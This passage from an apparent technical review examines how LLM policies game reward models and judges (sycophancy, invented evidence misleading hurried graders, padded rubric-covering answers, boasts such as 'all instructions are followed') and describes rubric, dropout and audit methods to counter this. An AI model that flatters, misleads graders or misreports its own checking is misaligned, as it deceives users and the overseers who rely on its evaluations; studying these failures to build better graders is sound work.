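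The bonus in these experiments was large, equal to half the range of the clean score, and the judge added it every time. Real graders' biases are usually smaller and less regular, so they may take longer to show up in a policy or stay hidden among genuine improvements.

### Rewards from users' reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot on "love" reactions, the hearts users can attach to a message. About 0.1% of messages get one. Meta chose them partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. Meta trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual rates of hearts.

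Meta then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to this reward. All three used fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Meta tested each version with real users, on at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
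| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also began to say goodbye when the user wasn't leaving. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, the version with the highest weight said "bye" turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

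Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. The reward model predicted hearts well, but it could not distinguish the farewell from what had made the conversation pleasant. Han and colleagues also found that it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

The warmth is harder to assess than the farewells, since saying goodbye to someone who has just arrived doesn't help them. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where users may want a warm reply. The lower helpfulness scores came from a reward model trained on expert annotators' choices, which may score warmth lower than these users would.

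Length hardly changed (+1% and −2%), while the cues the team had not checked in advance did change. The team had expected trouble with length and made sure beforehand that the reward model's scores were only weakly correlated with it.

The formula predicted the direction of the change in these figures much better than its size. Going from 0.72% to 2.0% multiplies the odds of a "bye" by 2.8. If tripling the weight had tripled the bonus, the share should have reached about 14%, but it reached only 2.8%. The formula's assumptions don't hold here because Meta trained on the three rewards with separate sets of prompts and for a limited number of steps.

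OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was similar, but it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks instead of hearts. OpenAI combined the clicks with other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Changing the weights on reward signals can turn a net penalty for flattery into a net reward in this way. Suppose the main signal takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer and user feedback adds 0.4. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the net reward for flattery is −0.16. With equal weights, it is 0.05, so training now favors flattery even though neither signal has changed. These numbers are invented because OpenAI published none. The company called its explanation an early assessment.

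OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good but did not test for it, and its user trial relied on the same kind of reaction that had helped train the model. If users reward flattery, both the training and the trial will favor it. OpenAI has since said it will treat problems with personality and honesty as grounds for blocking a release, even when trial results are good.

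### When neither the grader nor the policy can know the answer

For a time, the standard evidence that training teaches models to fool people was an experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the method of training on human preferences described above, to train one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. They approved the outputs 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often after the models were trained, but the outputs were hardly more correct.

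| Training | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and backed them with more convincing invented evidence. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. These are signs of competence more than effort, but a hurried grader would take them for careful work.

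In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report a serious flaw in the experiment's code, which cut each story, typically about 5,000 tokens long, to fewer than 500. In roughly 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. The policy therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not identify correct answers, so training could improve only the quality of the argument.

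Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They used a newer policy, Llama 3.1, and gave both models the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, with no sign of reward hacking. When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original reward hacking. They did not repeat the other two versions or the tests with people.

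They accept that training on human approval gives a policy an incentive to mislead, and note that products trained on user feedback have done so. Their results suggest that this incentive matters most when the policy can't earn the reward through honest work. If the policy can find the right answer and the grader can recognize it, the policy can earn the reward by being correct instead of by sounding convincing.

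### Rewards from rubrics

A rubric should help, because it gives the grader criteria to check. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. In some runs a weak LLM judge (GPT-4o-mini) decided which criteria an answer met, and in others a much more accurate one (GPT-OSS-120B) did. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same criteria but was not used in training.

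At regular intervals, the researchers measured the share of the training judge's newly awarded credits that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in the same way on medical questions.

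Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, though the weak judge made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or left unsupported. In 29%, it accepted something that was on the right topic but didn't meet the criterion. An answer that mentions every topic but gives few specifics will benefit from all three kinds of mistake.

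The reward from the weak judge kept rising until the end of training, so the researchers couldn't use it to decide when to stop. They found a signal they could use instead, which didn't require the panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without it. This gap closes as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. Progress in closing the gap correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores, and under the weak judge it stalled or reversed at about the point where those scores peaked.

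Using a strong judge solved only part of the problem. On medical questions, the panel preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics contain. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require a claim to be true or something to be absent carried 8.6%. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should mention, but would find it very hard to list every way it could be bloated or subtly wrong. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6%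 to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew much longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

The panel may have preferred the untrained model partly because of its own bias. Lukassen and colleagues found that LLM judges released in 2026 tend to mark padded answers down, and nobody asked people to compare these answers. The increase in false claims suggests that the decline was real, but its size is uncertain. The researchers also did not test whether changing the balance of the criteria would change the answers, so the explanation is plausible but supported only by correlations.

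Even so, this is the closest of these experiments to displayed effort. The policy was rewarded for covering a list, with no bonus for looking thorough, and it learned to write long answers that mentioned everything on the list but were less often right.

### How a habit spreads

A habit that training rewards in one setting can turn up in others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains why ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins so often. One of the rewards used to train its optional "Nerdy" personality happened to favor metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of goblins rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so the other third appeared in responses to users who had not chosen it.

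The habit can spread when a developer reuses a model's outputs as training examples or preference data, because the next model learns the same cue from them. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and that it also overused those words.

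The goblins were so out of place that users and staff noticed them. A habit of claiming to have double-checked everything could spread the same way but would be much harder to notice, because the claim seems appropriate in almost any answer.

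## Rubrics and scoring methods that reduce the effect

For most of a century, employers have tried to base performance ratings more on the work and less on impressions. Four of their methods have close counterparts for LLM judges.

| Method | What it changes for a human rater | Counterpart for an LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviourally anchored scales | Each point on the scale has a description of the behaviour that earns it | A rubric that describes what an answer at each level contains |
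| Frame-of-reference training | Raters practise on examples, and a trainer explains the right scores | Graded examples in the prompt, or fine-tuning on experts' verdicts |
| Structured interviews | Interviewers ask everyone the same questions and score each answer on a set scale | The same instructions and rubric for every answer to a prompt |
| Accountability | Raters have to justify their scores to someone | A written reason for each verdict, which a person can spot-check |

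Anchored scales have a poor record of improving ratings. In *Getting rid of performance ratings* (Adler, Campion and colleagues, 2016), a published debate, Alan Colquitt, Kevin Murphy and Rob Ollander-Krane argue for abolishing ratings. They report that Landy and Farr, who had worked on such scales themselves, called for a halt to research on rating scales in 1980 because they thought the gains were so small. Later reviews suggested that users may like anchored scales better, but found little evidence that the scales made ratings in organisations more reliable or valid.

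Frame-of-reference training has done better. In a typical session of about 45 minutes, a trainer goes through each criterion and describes behaviour at different levels. The raters then score a practice video, discuss their scores and learn the correct scores and the reasons for them. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, reviewed this method alongside three other kinds of training, and Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated the review with more than four times as many studies. They conclude that the training makes ratings more accurate. It seems to help most with differential accuracy, roughly how well scores on a criterion follow real differences between people.

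The benefit is less certain in practice. Maniar, in *The effect of rater training*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to this training or none before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying. He found no significant effect, though a trial this small could easily miss a moderate one. Colquitt and his co-authors say that training has not markedly improved ratings in organisations either. They think supervisors already know how to rate accurately but often have reasons not to. An LLM judge has no working relationship to protect, so training might help it more than it helps supervisors.

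In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) at Meta gave an LLM judge something close to frame-of-reference training. Experts decided whether answers met each criterion of a rubric and explained why. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick on these verdicts and explanations, then trained it further with a reward for matching the experts. Its agreement with experts, measured by F1 score (0 to 1), rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and 0.728 after the second. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.723 without this training, so choosing a better judge can work about as well.

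An older kind of training only warns raters about halo and leniency. Raters follow the advice a little, but Colquitt and his co-authors doubt that this makes ratings more accurate and think it could make them less accurate. Telling an LLM judge to ignore length carries a similar risk. That instruction may be why the newest judges in Lukassen and colleagues' tests penalized padded answers.

Structured interviews reduce differences in how interviewers treat candidates, but candidates can still promote themselves in every answer, and those who do tend to get higher ratings. Similarly, a fixed rubric doesn't remove surface cues such as enthusiasm from the text, so the judge can still react to them.

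Accountability can improve ratings or bias them. In *Effects of Rater Accountability*, Mero and Motowidlo (1995) had 247 students rate simulated subordinates on video, setting each subordinate's true performance by mixing good and bad scenes. Students who had to justify their ratings in writing were more accurate. But when told that a subordinate's earlier ratings had been too low, they gave higher ratings than students who didn't have to justify theirs. *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993) describes the same pattern in earlier research. People who knew the views of whoever would review their decision moved towards those views, while people who didn't know them thought more carefully. A developer who asks an LLM judge for reasons should therefore avoid mentioning what score anyone expects.

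### Marking with an official answer

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested whether cheap LLM judges can mark exams reliably with a rubric. The 24 questions came from national exams in Taiwan and ranged from short answers to essays. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered the questions and then marked all the answers. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges for 0.2%.

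The judges showed no clear sign of a length bias. Sonnet's answers averaged about 520 characters and Luna's about 230, but they scored nearly the same, with 87.5% and 86.8% of full marks. Longer answers to the same question still tended to score higher, with correlations of .60 to .74, which Lin attributes to their covering more of the rubric's criteria.

This is weaker evidence than a matched pair would give. With only two families of writers, a small bonus for length could have hidden a small difference in quality. The length comparison also uses only rubric scores, so it can't show that the rubric removed a bias. Other judges from 2026 gave padding no credit when they compared two answers without a rubric, and Lin's judges might have done the same.

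Lin tested what the rubric contributes to reliability by removing parts of it for twelve of the questions. The table gives the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than disagreement between judges.

| What the judges had | Intraclass correlation | Rise in average score, as a share of full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 | None (baseline) |
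| Official answer where one existed, no criteria or levels | 0.888 | 1.6% |
| Only the question and the student's answer | 0.628 | 7.4% |

The detailed criteria added almost nothing once the judges had the official answer. Without the official answer, the judges scored more generously and agreed less, and the gaps between the writers' scores shrank to 68% of their original size on the median question. The gaps remained on a mathematics question and a civics question, where the judges could work out the answer themselves. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the gaps shrank to about a third of their original size.

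An official answer helps because it lets the judge check the content instead of relying on cues. Open-ended work often has no official answer, so the result may not carry over to it. Lin's essays come closest to such work. Even with a 26-level rubric, the judges' scores for the six writers' essays differed by no more than 4% of full marks. Nobody marked the essays by hand, so it is unclear whether they were about equally good or the judges could not tell them apart.

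A correct reference answer doesn't guarantee careful marking, either. GPT-4o had the correct legal analysis when it passed three draft judgments that Polish examiners had failed. A legal argument can differ from the reference answer in many ways, some of them valid, so comparing the two still takes legal judgement.

### When a criterion's wording predicts the verdict

A rubric can help only if the judge compares the answer with it. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a small text classifier to predict an LLM judge's verdicts from the wording of the criteria, without the question or the answer. Its scores on standard measures of accuracy were above 0.5 and sometimes above 0.8, even after correcting for the imbalance between passes and fails.

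Even a perfect judge's verdicts could be partly predicted from the wording of the criteria, because nearly every answer meets a criterion such as "is written in English" and few meet one that asks for a rare drug interaction. Bagaria and colleagues therefore changed one part of the task at a time. They used 493 pairs of answers in which one answer was meant to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it, but the judge gave different verdicts in only 37.7% of the pairs. When they kept the answer and reversed the criterion, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers by one model and 32.2% for answers by another.

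Another small model altered the answers and criteria, and although the researchers reviewed them, some of the failures may come from faulty alterations. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, is also small and old. By contrast, Lin's judges gave a blank answer sheet zero marks every time and the official answers 99% on average, so their scores clearly depended on the answers. But developers often use small judges in training because they are cheap, and a detailed rubric doesn't help if the judge's scores depend little on whether the answer meets it.

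### Rewriting "thorough and engaging"

Vague criteria leave the most room for surface cues. Suppose a shopper asks what an $80 jacket will cost with 25% off and then a coupon for another 20% off, and whether that makes 45% off. The price is $48, because the coupon takes 20% off the reduced price of $60, and the total discount is 40%. Here are two possible answers:

- **Plain and correct:** "You'll pay $48. The first discount brings the price to $60, and the coupon takes 20% off that, not off $80. Together they make 40% off, not 45%."
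- **Eager and wrong:** "What a fantastic find! I've gone through this carefully and double-checked every step. Add 25% and 20% and you get 45% off, so you'll pay just $44. Enjoy your new jacket!"

If the only criterion is "thorough and engaging", scored from 0 to 10, a grader has no clear reason to mark the second answer down for its price. A grader who applies the criterion literally might give the plain answer 5 and the eager one 8. The criterion also combines two requirements, and a judge may give credit when an answer meets only one, as the training judges often did in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues.

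Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, require each criterion to check one thing, to include the facts needed to judge it, and not to overlap with the others. A rubric along those lines might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Plain and correct | Eager and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the final price as $48 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Says that the total discount is less than 45% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
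| Explains that the coupon applies to $60, not $80 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Makes no claim about how carefully the answer was prepared | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Has a friendly tone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Friendliness still earns a point, but it can't make up for a wrong price. An eager answer with the right figures and explanation would score 9, the same as the plain one, and a friendly answer that didn't boast about its checking would score 10. The developer should add up the points instead of asking the judge for an overall score, because the judges that Cao and colleagues studied gave the same attributes very different weights.

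The rewriting is easy here because the question has a definite answer, $48. A letter of condolence has no single correct answer. A rubric can check that the letter mentions the memory the user supplied and gives no unwanted advice, but graders must still judge whether it is moving, and surface cues can affect that part of the score.

### Attacking a rubric before training

A rubric that looks sound may still have gaps, which a policy can find during training. RubricArmor, the method that Yang, Zhang and colleagues propose, looks for them first. It uses LLM agents in a loop:

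1. One agent writes a rubric from the user's request.
2. An attacker writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion while failing the task, and names the fault.
3. A verifier grades the answer. If it gets full marks, a quality judge that has not seen the rubric decides whether the fault is real and serious.
4. If it is, a repair agent revises the rubric to catch the fault.
5. The revision stands if the answer now loses marks and a review agent finds the other valid criteria intact.

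The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision. In the jacket example, an attacker could write a friendly answer with the right price and explanation, then advise the shopper to use the coupon before the sale discount to save more. That advice is wrong because the order makes no difference, but the answer would still get all 10 points. A repair might require any remark about the order of the discounts to be correct.

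The researchers tested the rubrics by scoring pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Averaged over nine sets of pairs, the initial rubrics picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, the repaired rubrics 77.1%, and the best competing method 74.0%. Repair barely increased the number of criteria (from 4.4 to 4.7 on one benchmark), so the improvement came from better criteria.

Writing out the flawed answer mattered. When the attacker only described possible faults and the repair agent acted on them without confirmation, overall accuracy was 71.7%. On a set of difficult chat questions, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 69.1%, below that of the original rubrics. Yang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that repairs for imaginary faults penalize valid answers.

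They also trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 real user requests and compared the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a policy's answers to a reference model's. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Rubrics used in training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
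|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 27.7% | 28.9% |
| Initial rubrics | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Best competing method for generating rubrics | 40.0% | 31.9% |
| RubricArmor | 39.6% | 33.6% |

The competing method had a slightly higher raw win rate, but RubricArmor's was higher once length was held constant. RubricArmor's gain over the original policy still shrank from 11.9 points to 4.7 after the length correction, so part of it probably came from longer answers. For the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the gain was about 8.7 points with or without the correction.

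### Criteria against self-praise

RubricArmor tries to predict how a policy will exploit a rubric, whereas He, Li and colleagues at Meta added criteria after seeing it happen. Early in their training runs, the policy began adding sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge into giving high scores. The researchers then added two criteria to every rubric. One requires a "clean response without any weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation". The other checks whether the answer is complete, with its last sentence intact.

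These additions are powerful because an answer earns a reward of 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, so a single boast can lose it the whole reward. If the reward were the share of criteria met, a boast that failed one criterion out of ten would lower the reward by only 0.1, and the policy would still gain from boasting if the boast fooled the judge on two others.

He, Li and colleagues say the new criteria fully solved the problem, but they support this only with examples, not with counts of self-praise before and after. They had also fine-tuned the judge, which they say made it harder to fool. The first criterion is rather vague and names only one trick. A policy that stopped praising itself could still write reassuring lists of checks it never made.

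### Scoring a random part of the rubric

A policy can exploit a fixed rubric because the same criteria earn credit at every training step. Many rubrics include general criteria such as "well-organized", which a policy can satisfy by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the content. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly omits some criteria at each step, so this tactic earns credit less reliably.

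The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and a judge grades all of them on the full rubric. The method then drops a fraction f of the criteria, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest:

reward = Σ (weight of kept criterion × verdict) / Σ (weight of kept criterion)

Each verdict is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. Training reinforces the answers that score above the average of the 16, so the judge must apply the same criteria to all 16. The method draws a new selection of criteria the next time the prompt comes up, and it needs no extra calls to the judge.

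The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and regularly had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same policy on separate benchmarks. Without dropout, the stronger judge's medical score for the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for that policy.

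| Training questions | Criteria dropped | Best score during training | Average score, steps 400 to 600 | Criteria wrongly credited by the training judge, steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medical | About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| Medical | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
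| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Average scores for smaller policies rose by 0 to 5.3 points. On medical questions, dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

Dropout slows the decline but does not prevent it. On science questions, the policy lost 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The peaks were similar, so a developer who could stop training at the right moment would gain little from dropout. Dropout is more useful when nobody can tell where the peak is, which is common if the only score comes from the training judge.

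Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest an explanation based on noise. On average, dropout shrinks every answer's lead over the others by the same proportion, and training cancels this out by rescaling the rewards. But it makes some leads less reliable than others:

variance of an answer's lead = f(1 − f) × Σ (lead on each criterion)²

Suppose two answers are each 4 points ahead of the average. The first gets its whole lead from one criterion, and the second leads by 1 point on each of four. With f = 50%, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The model should therefore learn more slowly from an answer that excels on one criterion than from one that is better on several.

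The researchers call this an intuition, not an established mechanism, and they ran each setting only once. One reason to doubt it is that each prompt gets its own random selection of criteria, so a tidy summary that satisfies "well-organized" on every prompt would still earn credit on about half of them at every step, and much of the noise should average out. Dropout also doesn't change the rubric's balance, so if most of the criteria reward an answer for including things, most of the randomly chosen ones will too.

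Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout further. If "clear", "well-organized" and "easy to follow" all reward the same bulleted summary, dropping each with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. The researchers' second method, Block Dropout, groups similarly worded criteria and drops them together, which would remove these three half the time. It gave better scores than ordinary dropout on both sets of questions and at every model size.

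They also tested the opposite approach, giving extra weight to the criteria that best separate a policy's answers. With this approach, the average medical score was 27.0%, lower than with no intervention. They suggest the extra weight may fall on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

### What these methods cost

A rubric gives credit only for what its author thought of. Under the jacket rubric, an answer would earn nothing for warning the shopper that some stores don't accept coupons on sale items. The author could add a criterion for other useful information, but that would invite padding again. Warmth is also hard to weight, because one point out of ten may be right for a question about a discount but far too little for a message to someone who has just lost a job.

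Developers can also overcorrect. Since the newest judges already penalize padding, a criterion that rewards brevity could lead them to reject useful detail. Adjusting a ranking for length and formatting can also remove credit for useful detail, and counterexamples in preference data can train a reward model to penalize a cue instead of ignoring it. It is safer to limit length only where the task calls for it, such as by checking that an answer stays within the word count the user asked for.

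The methods differ most in how many model calls they need. Scoring each criterion separately takes more calls than scoring the whole rubric at once. RubricArmor may need several calls in each of up to seven rounds, but it runs only once per rubric, before training begins. A stronger judge costs more at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues put the price of their stronger judge at about 20 times that of the training judge, so they used it only for periodic checks.

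Adding judges may be a poor use of money when an official answer is available. In Lin's study, reliability was 0.923 with two judges and 0.922 with six. Fine-tuning a judge shifts much of the work to people, since He, Li and colleagues needed experts' verdicts on answers to about 19,000 prompts.

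## How to audit a grader for these biases

An audit estimates how much a grader overrewards each cue on a list. The result applies only to that grader with the instructions it was given. A developer should repeat the audit after changing the grader's model, prompt or rubric, and have the new grader re-mark a fixed set of essays to check whether it marks more harshly or leniently.

### Building the pairs

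The auditor first lists the cues to test, before seeing any results. If the grader is used to rank models, the list should cover the cues that some of those models display more than others. If it is used for training, the list should also include cues that a policy could easily learn, such as claiming to have checked the work carefully.

It helps to test the audit with a cue that is irrelevant to quality, such as whether an answer starts with a vowel. If the cue seems to affect the grader's scores, something is wrong with the audit. Reber and colleagues tested their rewriting method this way. They added typos to film reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite those reviews to start with a consonant, and vice versa. Comparing each original with its rewrite suggested that initial vowels lowered the reward model's scores, because GPT-4o had also corrected the typos. Comparing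 two rewrites gave an effect near zero. Using the same method, they estimated that length raised scores from several leading reward models much less than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

The next step is to make the matched pairs. Where possible, the auditor should add the cue as a sentence and leave the rest of the answer untouched. Changing tone or structure usually requires a rewrite. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the audit should then compare the two versions for facts, reasoning and omissions, and discard any pair that differs in these. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had people rate their rewrites for length and tone, and the ratings showed no loss of quality. The auditor should also remove the cue from answers that already had it, because Reber and colleagues found that adding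 and removing a cue can have effects of quite different sizes.

The auditor should send some unedited answers to the grader twice as a control, as Lukassen and colleagues did in their tests. If the grader changes 5% of its verdicts on a rerun, the formula in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives a sample size of about 185 items to detect an increase of 5 percentage points over that rate, and about 477 to detect an increase of 3.

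The version with the cue should come first in a random half of the pairs. An LLM judge can grade every pair in both orders, but the two verdicts on a pair count as one observation.

### How many pairs

The same formula gives the number of pairs needed to tell a real preference p from an even split:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning the audit will detect a preference of this size four times in five. An auditor who tests ten cues has ten chances of a false alarm, so the usual correction divides the 5% by ten, which replaces 1.96 with 2.81.

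| True preference for the version with the cue | Pairs needed for a single cue | Pairs needed per cue when testing ten |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 8,300 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,330 |
| 60% | 195 | 330 |
| 65% | 85 | 145 |

Higher power requires more observations. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether judges favour their own answers, gives 114 observations as the requirement for detecting a 65% rate with 90% power.

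These numbers hold only if the pairs are independent. Ten pairs made from answers to one prompt provide less information than ten pairs from different prompts. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect LLM judgements, 8,387 observations came from only 63 items and carried about as much information as 870 independent ones. If an audit's verdicts were as correlated within each prompt as *AMEL*'s were within each item, using ten pairs per prompt would raise the number of pairs required from 780 to about 1,240.

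Suppose the version with the cue wins 429 of 780 comparisons, or 55%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.5% to 58.5%. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the cue's weight is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.34. For a grader that accepts or rejects single answers, the auditor counts how often the cue turned a rejection into an acceptance and how often it did the reverse. McNemar's test is the standard way to check whether the two counts differ by more than chance would produce.

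A non-significant result doesn't show that a grader is unbiased. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures how consistent judges are when their prompt is reworded. An earlier version, with three judges from one company, reported no effect on factuality tasks. With 24 judges, only four of the effects were within the range that the study treats as too small to matter. An auditor should set this kind of range in advance and call the grader unbiased only if the whole confidence interval for the effect lies inside it.

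### Why a judge's stated reasons are not enough

Many LLM judges explain their verdicts, and reading the explanations takes less work than running an audit. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether the explanations reveal what influenced the verdict. The study used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. Below each pair, the researchers added an invented label for each text, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)", and then swapped the labels. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which text was better and briefly explained why.

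GPT-4o chose the first Reddit answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and its rival to 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. Gemini's largest shift was on stories. It chose the first story 83% of the time when the labels attributed it to a human and its rival to an LLM, and 61% after the swap. In their explanations, the judges never mentioned a label and instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness. The smallest shifts, such as Gemini's 4 points for the date of a story, could be due to chance because there were only 100 pairs.

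*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows results for two kinds of label on the stories. The shift is the change in how often a judge chose the first story when the labels were swapped.

| Judge | Shift towards the "new" story | Explanations mentioning the date | Shift towards the "educated" author | Explanations mentioning education |
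|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 points | 0% | 8 points | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 points | 1% | 19 points | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 points | 0% | 35 points | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 points | 5% | 74 points | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 points | 0% | 65 points | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 points | 0% | 46 points | 5.5% |

On the Reddit answers, two judges mentioned the cues more often. Qwen3 235B mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations and education in 76%, and Gemma 3 27B mentioned them in 46% and 58%. The date still shifted their verdicts by 32 and 37 points, respectively. Qwen3 235B also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, although the ethnicity labels shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. An explanation can therefore omit a cue that affected the verdict, or mention one that had little effect.

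The prompt in these studies listed the verdict before the reason, so the judges probably chose first and explained afterwards. But asking for the reasoning first may not help much. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) examined the written reasoning of models that decided on job, loan and university applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence linked the applicant to a minority religion. Where that sentence changed the decision, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion.

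None of these studies tested displayed effort or enthusiasm. Those cues are part of the answer, so an explanation might mention them more readily than it would mention a label. But "thorough" or "engaging" in an explanation could refer to real substance or to padding, and the auditor would still need matched pairs to find out which.

### What happens inside a judge

Before looking for the influence of cues in the judge's internal computations, Xu and colleagues measured how seven judges' scores, from 1 to 10, responded to seven kinds of cue on 4,500 questions. A claim of effort, "This response has been carefully revised and professionally refined", raised Llama 3.1 8B's scores by 0.4 to 1.2 points, depending on the benchmark. It was the only favourable cue that clearly raised them. A note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful lowered its scores. Stronger judges reacted less.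 On average, five favourable cues raised scores by 0.24 points for Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.02 for GPT-4.1. Unfavourable cues still lowered GPT-4.1's scores by 0.36 points.

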